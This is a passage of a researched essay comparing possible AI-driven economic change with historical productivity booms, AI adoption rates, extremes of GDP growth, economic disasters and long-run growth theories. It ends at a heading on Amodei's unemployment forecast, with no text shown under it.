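High unemployment can also raise measured productivity. Suppose nine workers each produce $100 an hour and a tenth produces $40. The ten average $94 an hour. If the firm lays off the tenth worker in a recession, the average rises to $100, a gain of 6%, although nobody produces more than before. The same happens across an economy when low-productivity businesses close. In 2020, American output per hour jumped when restaurants and hotels laid off millions of workers, because the people still working were mostly in industries with higher output per hour.

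*The economics of AI-driven productivity*, by the investment firm State Street, notes that American productivity growth often strengthens as unemployment rises, and suggests that causation runs both ways. Firms under pressure cut low-return projects and look for savings, while better technology lets them produce the same output with fewer people. A chart of the two series can't separate these explanations. Recessions also don't always raise productivity, because firms that keep underused workers lower it. The net effect depends on how readily employers lay people off.

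This is also a possible objection to the technology studies. If recessions force firms to reorganise and drive the weakest out of business, technology will seem to improve in the same years that hours fall, even though the recession caused both. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their other results count against it. In the years when technology improved, output hardly changed and household spending on housing and durable goods rose, whereas in a recession output falls and households put off buying homes and cars.

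A recession can also speed up job losses from automation. Briggs notes that employers have tended to eliminate routine jobs during downturns, when they were looking for savings and expected to automate those jobs within a few years anyway. If firms do the same with AI, job losses that Goldman spreads over ten years could happen in one or two, when few other employers are hiring. Goldman's rule would then understate the rise in unemployment even if its productivity forecast were right.

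## How large productivity booms have been, and how long they took

Goldman's rule estimates how much unemployment rises for a given productivity gain, so using it requires a forecast of the gain. The usual precedents are steam, electricity and computing. None of them raised annual productivity growth by more than about two percentage points, and steam took about eighty years to have its largest effect.

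| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computing (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1769, James Watt's patent | 1882, Edison's New York power station | 1971, microprocessor |
| Wide use | 1830, level with water power | about 1920, half of factory power | 1993, nearly half of workers |
| Peak effect | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| Wait from invention to start of peak | about 80 years | about 40 years | 25 years |
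| Peak contribution to annual productivity growth | 0.4 points | 0.3–1.0 points | 1.1–1.8 points |

Most of these estimates come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who applied the same method to all three technologies. The wait appears to get shorter each time, but that depends partly on where the count starts and ends. Steam's count could start earlier, because Watt improved a type of engine that mines had used for decades. If computing's count began in 1951, when companies could first buy an electronic computer, its wait would be about 45 years, longer than electricity's. Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives steam's lag as about 80 years, while the abstract of the published version, Crafts (2004), gives it as about a hundred. The first figure matches the start of the peak period and the second matches its end.

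### How to calculate a technology's contribution

Growth accounting divides productivity growth among its sources. A new technology contributes when firms install more of the equipment, and when its producers get better at making or running it:

contribution = (equipment's share of national income × growth in equipment per worker) + gains in the technology's own production

The calculation uses the share of income because firms tend to buy equipment until the last unit earns roughly what it costs. If steam engines earn 1% of national income, 10% more of them should add about 0.1% to output.

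In Britain between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines, the kind that drove mills and mines, earned 1.2% of national income. Steam horsepower per worker grew 5.2% a year. Meanwhile, better boilers and higher pressures made steam power cheaper, which saved the economy 1.2% of GDP over the twenty years, or 0.06% a year. The contribution was therefore:

(1.2% × 5.2%) + 0.06 = 0.12 points a year

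Railways, which also ran on steam, added another 0.26 points, for a total of 0.38, or 0.41 with steamships. These figures leave out spillovers, meaning benefits to other firms that the equipment's owners weren't paid for. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, looked for an upper limit by crediting steam with all the productivity gains in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860, which would add only 0.22 points.

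Computing had a larger effect than steam mainly because the equipment improved faster. In the late 1990s, 1.8% of American income came from computer hardware, not much more than the share that had come from steam engines in Britain. But the stock of hardware, adjusted for quality, grew 36% a year, so hardware contributed about 0.65 percentage points to annual growth (1.8% × 36%).

Some of that gap comes from better statistics. American agencies estimate what a computer of fixed quality would cost each year, so a faster machine at the same price counts as more equipment. Nobody has done this for steam engines, although horsepower captures part of their improvement. Crafts calculates that quality adjustment raises computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points. Without that adjustment, computing's contribution before 1995 would be similar to electricity's between 1899 and 1929, but still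 far larger than steam's.

For a forecast about AI, the change in total productivity growth is usually a better comparison than the contribution of a single technology. A technology can contribute one percentage point to growth without making growth one point faster, because firms that buy computers, for example, might otherwise have bought other machines. Computers, software and communications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, yet total productivity growth was low, at 1.36% a year.

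### Computing's slow start and late boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Using growth accounting, Oliner and Sichel (1994) concluded that nobody should have expected computer hardware to add much to growth in the 1980s. Hardware was still a very small part of the capital that businesses used, so even very fast growth in it made little difference to the total.

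Oliner and Sichel's later estimates, which Crafts used, cover all information technology (IT):

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From using more IT equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From producing IT more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Total IT contribution | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36% | 1.54% | 2.43% |

IT's contribution to productivity growth rose by 0.92 percentage points between the early and late 1990s, and productivity growth rose by 0.89, so IT can account for the whole acceleration. A San Francisco Fed (2001) breakdown, also from Oliner and Sichel, attributes slightly less to IT, about four-fifths of an acceleration of 1.04 points between 1991–95 and 1996–99. It attributes 0.45 points to greater use of IT and 0.37 to more efficient production of it.

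Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated a lower total IT contribution, 1.07 points for 1995–98. Their broader definition of national income includes the services people get from their own cars and appliances, which makes IT's share of income smaller. That definition doesn't fit the data available for steam and electricity, so Crafts preferred Oliner and Sichel's figures for historical comparisons. Both sets of estimates show IT's contribution rising sharply after 1995.

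More than 40% of IT's contribution in 1996–2001 came from producing the equipment, much of which American firms made in the United States. This part may be smaller for AI, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips.

The boom lasted about nine years. Investment in IT slowed after 2000, but productivity kept growing fast until about 2004. In 2014 the Federal Reserve economist John Fernald showed that the productivity slowdown began before the financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produce IT or use it heavily, which suggests that the gains from IT had faded. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that IT still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but less than during the boom.

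### How much of the 1920s boom came from electricity

American manufacturing had an even sharper boom in the 1920s. Its TFP growth rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29, according to the older estimates that most historians have used. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of this acceleration to electric motors, which let manufacturers redesign their factories.

Paul David and Gavin Wright tested the idea by comparing industries. Productivity growth sped up more in industries that adopted electric motors faster, which implied that motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added 0.7 points to national TFP growth. Crafts included the direct effects of power stations and electrical equipment, and estimated that electricity contributed a total of 0.98 points a year in the 1920s, almost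 half of all growth in GDP per person. Without the spillovers from factory redesign, the total is about 0.3 points.

The case for electricity therefore rests mostly on one statistical comparison, and a later study got a much smaller result from a similar one. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated TFP for 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941. They attributed more growth to workers' rising education than earlier researchers had, which lowered their estimates of TFP growth, and they compared more manufacturing industries than David had. They still found spillovers from electric motors in the 1920s, but these added only 0.16 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the whole economy. With another 0.07 points from the electrical industries' own productivity gains, electricity accounted for 0.23 of the 1.63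 points of annual TFP growth, or 14%.

That figure covers only TFP, so it leaves out the effect of installing more equipment. Crafts earlier estimated that effect at about 0.23 points. Together they come to a little under half a point a year, which is probably the best single estimate for electricity at its peak.

The estimate could be too low. Bakker and colleagues warn that economists have no agreed method for measuring spillovers. Comparing industries also misses any benefit that all of them shared equally, and the estimate doesn't cover spillovers in shops and offices. But the spillovers would have to be several times larger than estimated for electricity to explain most of the boom.

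The rest of the growth came from many sources. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and the communication and entertainment industries together accounted for only about half of TFP growth in the 1920s, including spillovers. The three industries that contributed most between 1899 and 1941 were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Bakker and colleagues attribute the growth to an educated workforce, research spending and strong competition, which drove inefficient firms out of business. If productivity booms while firms are adopting AI, some of the boom will probably have other causes too.

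### The fastest sustained growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity series for American business outside farming begins in 1947. The table shows the periods when productivity grew fastest, with growth rates rounded to the nearest half a percentage point because the Bureau regularly revises the figures.

| Length | Period | Growth per year | Growth in the preceding period | Acceleration |
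|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1961–66 | 3.5% | 2.5% (1956–61) | 1 point |
| 5 years | 1998–2003 | 3.5% | 2% (1993–98) | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 1958–68 | 3% | 2.5% (1948–58) | 0.5 points |
| 9 years | 1995–2004 | 3% | 1.5% (1973–95) | 1.5 points |
| 25 years | 1948–73 | just under 3% | no matching series | – |

The post-war decades had the longest run of fast productivity growth, but growth was already fairly fast before the 1960s boom, so that boom was a small acceleration. The IT boom was a larger acceleration because it reached about the same growth rate from a much lower start.

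The closest comparable data for the period before 1948 come from Bakker and colleagues, and include farms. Output per hour grew about 2.2% a year between 1899 and 1941. The post-war figure with farms included is a little over 3%, roughly one percentage point higher. TFP growth rose gradually, from 1.63% a year in the 1920s to 1.86% in 1929–41, 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. The fastest growth therefore came decades after electricity's supposed peak, and TFP grew faster even during the Depression years than in the 1920s.

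No five-year stretch in the Bureau's series has averaged 4% productivity growth. The five-point gain in the last section's example would be more than three times the largest acceleration in the table. A single industry can accelerate far more, but its effect on national productivity growth depends on its size. Manufacturing's 4.8-point acceleration in the 1920s added only about 1.2 points nationally, because manufacturing produced about a quarter of output.

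Since 1948, productivity growth has risen by a percentage point or more and stayed at the higher rate for about a decade only once, starting in 1995. That is one case in about 68 possible starting years. With the Jeffreys correction, this gives a rough base rate for another such boom beginning of about 2% a year, or 20% over ten years. A forecaster should therefore allow for another boom as large as the one in IT, but not expect it.

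### Why the gains took so long

Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. In a Manchester textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and for many users water power was cheaper. High-pressure engines then cut the cost to £8 by 1870. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a mid-century high-pressure engine burned about five. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

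With electricity, the larger obstacle was the factory. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and left everything else alone. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials more easily and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But few owners would demolish a working factory to do this, so much of the change waited for new factories.

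Crafts names similar causes in the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*: the technology improves in small steps, the equipment gets cheaper gradually, and firms take time to reorganise. Computers improved and got cheaper early, and faster than steam engines or motors ever had, but firms still had to write software, train staff and change how they worked.

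*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this kind of reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around a new technology. Output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls 10%. The ten employees have produced a better way of working, but statisticians mostly don't count that as output. The next year all 100 return to normal work and produce $11 million. Measured productivity rises 22%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

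On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, like a J. The distortion appears in national figures when many firms increase their investment in reorganisation at once, and it reverses when they start to benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms' stock-market values to estimate how much of this hidden investment had accompanied spending on research, software and hardware. After correcting for it, they found that American TFP in 2017 was about 16% higher than in the official figures. Software accounted for much of the gap.

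The J-curve may help explain why productivity kept growing fast after IT investment slowed in 2000, since firms were still benefiting from earlier reorganisation. It is less useful for predicting a boom, because weak productivity growth after a new technology arrives fits both the early part of a J-curve and a technology that doesn't help much. Rising spending is only slightly better evidence. Esposito and Zhang report that private investment in American AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, which shows that investors expect large gains, but they could be wrong.

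### How fast AI has spread

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow adoption as one reason for their cautious growth forecasts. The standard evidence is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The average includes many poor countries, so it is not a good guide to the United States, which has usually adopted new technologies early.

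American data on the personal computer and the internet offer a closer comparison. Esposito and Zhang count the years from each technology's first usable product, which they take to be the home computers of 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in 2019. The AI figures come from a quarterly survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| Technology | Share of employed adults using it at work |
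|---|---|
| Personal computer, from 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
| Internet, from 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI, from 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

By this count, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as the computer. The internet figures may be unreliable, because a rise from 26% to 42% in one year is suspiciously large.

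How fast AI seems to have spread again depends on the starting date. Few people outside AI research used GPT-2, and most workers first encountered generative AI through ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Counting from then, AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years. This helps explain why Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, call AI's adoption speed unprecedented. They write that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. With either starting date, AI has had an advantage over computers and electricity, because people can use it on phones and computers they already own.

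Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. The Bureau then broadened its question to cover AI use in any part of the business, which raised the share to 17%. By October 2026 it had reached 24%.

The share of workers who use AI is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Appel and colleagues report that 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, double the share in 2023. That figure comes from a Gallup poll and includes anyone who used AI at least a few times a year; only 8% used it every day. Bick and colleagues, who also asked about time, found that workers were using generative AI during 5.7% of all working hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The workers estimated that it saved them 1.6% of all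 hours.

If workers used the saved time as productively as the rest of their working time, output per hour would be about 1.6% higher than without AI. Bick and colleagues estimated a gain of up to 1.3%. That is at most half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release, somewhat less than IT contributed in the 1970s and 1980s. Workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend some of it resting. But hours of use can understate AI's contribution, because a system that completes a task alone takes up little of the worker's time. Appel and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude handed over a complete task in 39% of conversations in August 2025, up from 27% about eight months earlier.

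Redesigned work is the hardest stage to measure, and probably the most important for productivity. Using a chatbot to draft emails is like replacing a factory's steam engine with one large motor. Connecting AI to a company's software so that orders or customer complaints no longer pass through several departments is closer to giving each machine its own motor. The best available sign of such redesign is how businesses build Claude into their own systems. Appel and colleagues classify 77% of that use as automation, compared with about half of chatbot use. But much of the business use is programming, and they suggest that many firms will have to reorganise their data and operations before AI can do more complex work.

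### How far faster adoption shortens the wait

The IT boom gives a rough estimate of when an AI boom might start. It began in 1996, 25 years after the microprocessor and 19 years after the first home computers. Esposito and Zhang date AI's equivalent of the microprocessor to 2012, when a program called AlexNet greatly improved image recognition. Adding 25 years to 2012, or 19 years to GPT-2's release in 2019, puts the start of an AI boom in 2037 or 2038.

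If timing depended only on how many people use the technology, an AI boom would start much earlier, around 2029. In 1993, three years before the productivity boom began, 46% of workers used computers, and almost the same share used AI in 2026. Faster adoption would therefore shorten the wait by eight or nine years.

Many people who used computers at work in 1993 used them for much of the day, while most AI users still use AI for a small part of their work. By 1993, firms had also spent years buying software and adjusting to computers. So 2029 is probably too early for a similar productivity boom from AI, unless firms can reorganise around AI much faster than they did around computers. They might, since AI can write software and help plan the changes, but one earlier technology isn't enough evidence to tell.

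Faster adoption can also raise annual productivity growth during a boom, even if the total gain is no greater. Crafts's figures imply that steam added about 20 percentage points to British productivity between 1830 and 1910, and that IT added about 27 points to American productivity between 1974 and 2001. If AI had the same total effect as IT but delivered it in ten years, it would add 2.7 points a year, compared with 1.8 for IT at its peak, but growth would fall back sooner.

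Most published forecasts are lower than this. Haskel's *AI and Productivity* (2025) compares Acemoglu's estimate of 0.064 points of TFP growth a year with Gal and colleagues' estimate of 0.14–0.38 points. Acemoglu's figure is about what efficiency gains in stationary steam engines contributed in 1850–70. Karger and colleagues cite an OECD estimate for labour productivity of 0.4–1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. The lower end is close to the likely contribution of electricity in the 1920s, and the upper end is above Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure for IT in the late 1990s. Goldman's 15% gain, if it arrived over ten years, would be about as large as the acceleration of 1995–2004.

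All these comparisons assume that AI affects productivity mainly by improving existing work. The IMF (2025) also describes AI as a new method of invention, which could raise productivity by speeding up research. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that Britain's industrial revolution had lasting importance because it brought a new method of invention, but that it did not bring rapid productivity growth in the short run. British TFP grew by about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831, and by only 0.75% a year over the next four decades.

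## How fast national output has grown and shrunk

A country's output can grow much faster than its productivity for a few years, because unemployed people can return to work and others can work longer hours. The fastest growth in frontier economies has come mostly from these increases in work. Poorer countries can grow quickly for longer by adopting methods that richer ones already use.

### Steady growth at the frontier

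American GDP per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015). Adjusted for inflation, it rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth averaged 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.2% from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it averaged 2.5% in the boom years of 1950–73 and 1.8% from 1973 to 1995. The trend still held in 2023, according to Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023).

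This steadiness is unusual. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, point out that a straight line drawn through a graph of American output before 1914, if extended, also fits the years after 1950, which is true of almost no other country. Judging steadiness by the long-run leader is also partly circular, because a country only counts as one if it has kept growing. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but nobody now uses it to represent the frontier.

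Total output grows faster than output per person when the population is growing. The blog Social Democracy 21st Century (2015) puts total American growth at 4.2% a year in 1950–73, with population growth contributing about 1.5 points. The population now grows by about half a percent a year, so output per person would have to grow by more than 3.5% a year to match that total. Karger and colleagues compare their economists' forecast of 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress to post-war growth, but the comparison holds only for total output, not for output per person.

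### The wartime boom

American output grew fastest during the Second World War. It rose 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

The economy could grow this fast because so much of it had been idle. Output in 1940 was only 20% higher than in 1929; growth of 3% a year would have made it 38% higher. Unemployment almost disappeared between 1940 and 1944, and many people who had not been looking for work took jobs. The number of people working, including the armed forces, rose by more than a third in those four years. Factories also ran extra shifts.

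Most of the extra output was military, and Barro and Ursúa found that consumer spending per person stayed fairly stable. Output fell 12% in 1946, after the war ended. From 1929 to 1948, which includes the Depression, the boom and the post-war fall, growth averaged an ordinary 3.5% a year.

Average growth rates depend heavily on the dates chosen. US output grew 10.3% a year between 1933 and 1943, but that decade began at the bottom of the Depression and ended at the height of wartime mobilisation. An economy with 4% unemployment has far fewer idle workers to hire than there were in 1933, so growth of 10% would have to come almost entirely from higher output per hour.

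### How often the United States has grown by 5%, 10% or 15%

The table counts annual growth from 1930 to 2025, and average growth over every five-year period since 1929.

| Growth of at least | Single years, out of 96 | Most recent year | Five-year periods, out of 92 | When those periods fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 24 | 2021 | 14 | 1932–46 and 1960–68 |
| 10% a year | 5 | 1943 | 3 | 1938–45 |
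| 15% a year | 3 | 1943 | 0 | – |

The five-year periods overlap, so the 14 cases of 5% growth come from only two episodes, and the three cases of 10% growth come from one. Growth averaged 14% a year in the fastest five-year period, which ended in 1943, and just under 6% a year in the fastest since World War II, 1961–66.

Even growth of 5% in a single year has become rare. It occurred in 14 of the 78 years since 1948, but only twice since 1980, in 1984 and 2021, both of which followed recessions. Growth has not reached 10% in any year since 1948, which implies a probability of about 0.6% a year after the Jeffreys correction.

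GDP can jump without a matching rise in what a country's workers produce. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there.

A forecaster who uses a bell curve will also underestimate the chance of extreme growth rates. U.S. real GDP growth has averaged 3.3% a year since 1930, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation implies growth of at least 15% about once in 150 years, but the U.S. had three such years in a row. It implies a fall as large as 1932's 12.9% about once in 3,400 years. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2020) found in *Disasters Everywhere* that extremes have been more common than a bell curve implies across advanced economies since 1870,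 even in peacetime.

### The fastest catch-up growth

Japan, South Korea and China grew much faster than any frontier economy has in peacetime. Besides copying foreign methods, they gained from millions of workers moving from farms to more productive jobs in factories and cities. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, give growth per person in each boom and in the period after it:

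| Country | Boom | Growth per person, per year | In the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–82 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| China | 1977–91 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | data end in 2010 |

China's fastest decade was 2000–10, when output per person grew 9.7% a year. Including population growth, total output grew about 10% a year both in that decade and in Japan's boom, which began when Japan's income per person was only about a third of America's. A rate of 10% is probably close to the fastest a large economy can grow for a decade when it can copy better methods from richer countries and isn't recovering from a slump.

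### How often growth speeds up, and how soon it slows

*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) counts how often countries start growing faster. It includes cases where a country's annual growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points and averaged at least 3.5% over the next eight years. Output also had to end above its previous peak, which excludes countries that were only recovering from a slump.

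In "Growth Accelerations", Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik found 83 accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. An acceleration began in 2.7% of the country-years in which one was possible, which gives a typical country about a 25% chance per decade. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Most accelerations had no clear link to economic reform, political change or other standard explanations, and most reforms did not lead to an acceleration. The base rate is therefore more useful to forecasters, who have little other evidence to use.

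The base rate for increases of that size is below 25% for a frontier economy. The largest accelerations were mostly in poor countries, including Ghana, Jordan and Haiti. The United States appears once, in 1961, when growth in output per person rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year. Productivity growth rose by only about one percentage point in the same period. Much of the rest came from higher employment, since the slow years before 1961 included two recessions.

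Fast growth also tends not to last. Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes since 1950 in which output per person grew more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, and their method could not detect episodes shorter than eight. Seven were still under way when the data ended. Of the other 21, 19 were followed by slower growth, and only South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991 sped up again. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average.

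Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Exceptional growth usually depends partly on temporary conditions, so the next decade tends to be more ordinary. Pritchett and Summers measured it by comparing each country's growth in one decade with its growth in the next, and found that only about 30% of a country's lead over the average carries over. For a country growing 8% a year in a world that averages 2%, the forecast for the next decade is:

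2 + 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 3.8% a year

The method did fairly well for China. In 2014, one version predicted growth per person of 5.0% a year for 2013–23, while extending the recent growth rate gave 9.7%. The actual rate was roughly 5.5%, according to official Chinese figures.

The same method is much less informative about the United States. American growth is already close to the world average, so regression to the mean and simple extrapolation give nearly the same forecast. But if AI raised American growth to 6% or more, this record would be a reason to expect growth to slow within about a decade. The main counterargument is that catch-up growth slows partly because a country runs out of methods to copy, whereas AI might keep producing new methods.

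### Economic disasters

Output can fall faster than it usually grows, because firms can close in weeks but take years to build. Barro and Ursúa, who made the standard catalogue of large falls, define an economic disaster as a drop of at least 10% in real GDP per person from a peak to the next low point, however many years it takes.

Good records from 36 countries show 152 disasters between 1870 and 2006. On average, output fell by 21% over three and a half years. The chance of a disaster starting in a given year was 3.7%, which is the number of disasters divided by the 4,123 country-years in which none was already under way. The rate was 2.9% in the 21 richer countries that belong to the OECD. Leaving out countries that were fighting a war lowers the overall rate to 2.6% and the average fall to 17%.

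Larger disasters are rarer, but less so than a forecaster might expect. Falls of at least 20% began in 1.2% of normal years, and falls of at least 40% began in 0.3%.

Barro and Ursúa also group disasters by period, which gives a rough guide to their causes. The counts by period include three countries with incomplete data, so they add up to more than 152.

| Period | Disasters | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
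| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Late 1930s, including the Spanish civil war | 5 | 16% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After 1945, OECD countries | 6 | 13% |
| After 1945, other countries | 24 | 17% |

The worst cases came from defeat or occupation in the Second World War, when output per person fell 74% in Germany and 66% in Greece. Two smaller American falls, in 1908 and 1914, coincided with banking panics. Ten of the 15 disasters in the 1920s reached their low point in 1920–21, and Barro and Ursúa suggest that the influenza epidemic of 1918–20 may have contributed. Disasters since 1945 include the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s and Argentina's currency collapse in 2001–02. Barro and Ursúa don't attribute any of the disasters they discuss to a new technology.

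These 152 disasters are far from independent, because the two world wars and the Depression each hit many countries at once. The estimated risk also depends heavily on which years are counted. The OECD rate of 2.9% a year implies about a 14% chance of a disaster within five years. Counting only the years after 1945 gives about 0.5% a year, or a little over 2% in five years, and two of the six disasters in that period were the British and American falls in output after wartime production ended. Barro and Ursúa prefer the longer record because, they argue, the United States avoided the worst of both wars largely by luck, so other countries' experience is a better guide to its risks than its own. That is a good argument for including war in the estimate, but it is weaker for financial crises, which deposit insurance has probably made less likely. Even so, Greek output fell by about a quarter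 between 2007 and 2013.

The worst American disaster was the Depression. Total output fell 26% between 1929 and 1933 while the population grew about 3%, so output per person fell 29%, the figure Barro and Ursúa report. (Jones describes the fall as nearly 20%, which is hard to reconcile with the official series.)

The 2020 recession was much faster but too small to qualify. Output fell about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and recovered most of the loss in the next three months. The annual figures show little of this. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real average of GDP and GDI*, which averages two measures of output, fell only 2.2% in 2020 and rose 6.4% in 2021.

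Recovery usually takes far longer. *Recovery from Economic Disasters* finds that the average loss of output exceeds 26% in the first few years and stays above 20% for as long as 20 years. The United States recovered unusually well from the Depression. Jones notes that output per person was passing its earlier peak by 1939.

### The argument from the very long run

All the records so far begin in 1870 or later. Over a much longer period, growth has not been steady at all. Jones gives these annual rates for Western Europe and the United States combined, and adding the first two columns gives the growth of total output:

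| Period | GDP per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1–1000 | −0.03% | 0.01% | −0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.43% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.01% | 2.25% |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94% | 0.76% | 2.70% |

World growth followed a similar path. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* estimates that output per person grew about 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1800, 1% a year in the nineteenth century and 2% a year in the twentieth.

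Some researchers conclude that acceleration is the normal pattern and that the steady growth since 1870 is a pause. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), divides two million years of history into eras of hunting, farming and industry. World output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double within days, though Hanson calls the evidence for this weak.

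David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits one continuous process instead of separate eras. In a simple version of such a model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = a × (output)^b

If b is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if b is one, it doubles whenever output doubles. In the second case, if the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on, so output becomes infinite within 200 years. Roodman's central projection reaches infinity around 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, he treats this as a sign that growth can be unstable, not as a literal forecast.

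Tom Davidson applies this history to AI in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Growth?* (2021), where "explosive" means that world output grows at least 30% a year. The argument has four premises:

1. More people produce more ideas.
2. Better ideas let the same land and labour produce more.
3. For most of history, higher output fed a larger population, which produced still more ideas.
4. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, but AI could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more AI systems that do research and other work.

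Jones describes the first three premises as a common explanation of the long acceleration. The loop speeds up growth only if the gains from new ideas outweigh the losses from crowding more people onto the same land.

If the premises are right, a century of steady growth is weak evidence against a large acceleration. Someone looking back over three centuries from 1820 would have seen total output grow about 0.4% a year, with no precedent for the 2.25% a year that followed. A similar increase today, more than fivefold, would take growth from 3% to about 16% a year.

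The early data are the weakest part of this argument. Nobody measured national output in the year 1000, and historians often estimate it by multiplying a guess about population by a guess about income per person. Even for the twentieth century, Barro and Ursúa found doubtful assumptions in Angus Maddison's dataset, which Jones uses for his long-run table. For example, Maddison assumed that Mexico's output grew smoothly through its revolution and civil war. Errors like this could explain the smaller increases in growth before 1820, but the rise after 1820 is too large for them to explain. Without the earlier increases, history would show a single large acceleration rather than a general tendency for growth to accelerate.

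Hanson's three eras also include only two transitions, the start of farming and the start of industry, which are too few to establish how large the next jump would be or when it would come. Jones mentions other explanations for the industrial take-off, including a shift from farming to manufacturing and growing investment in skills. Changes like these could happen once without leading to another acceleration.

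Growth since 1900 also counts against a simple version of the theory, because the world economy became many times larger without growing steadily faster. Falling birth rates may explain this, but if so, the forecast depends on the fourth premise, that AI can replace people in research and most other work, which can't be tested against economic history. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose review Karger and colleagues cite, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. They also warn that regulation, physical limits or difficulty controlling AI could prevent such growth.

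The long-run argument offers less support for a sudden change within a few years, because growth per person in the West was still well below its modern rate in the eighty years after 1820.

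## Checking what an AI scenario requires against the record

Most AI scenarios describe where the economy will end up and by what date. A forecaster can check one against the record in three steps:

1. Convert the scenario into points per year, using today's figure, the predicted figure and the time that remains.
2. Find the past case closest to it in speed, and separately the one closest in duration.
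3. If no case matches on both, name what would have to be different this time.

The second step needs two searches because almost any scenario can look ordinary next to a precedent that matches only its speed or only its duration. American unemployment rose faster in 2020 than any scenario below requires, but only for two months. Farming lost a larger share of American jobs than AI eliminates in any of these scenarios, but the decline took ninety years.

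### Amodei's unemployment forecast

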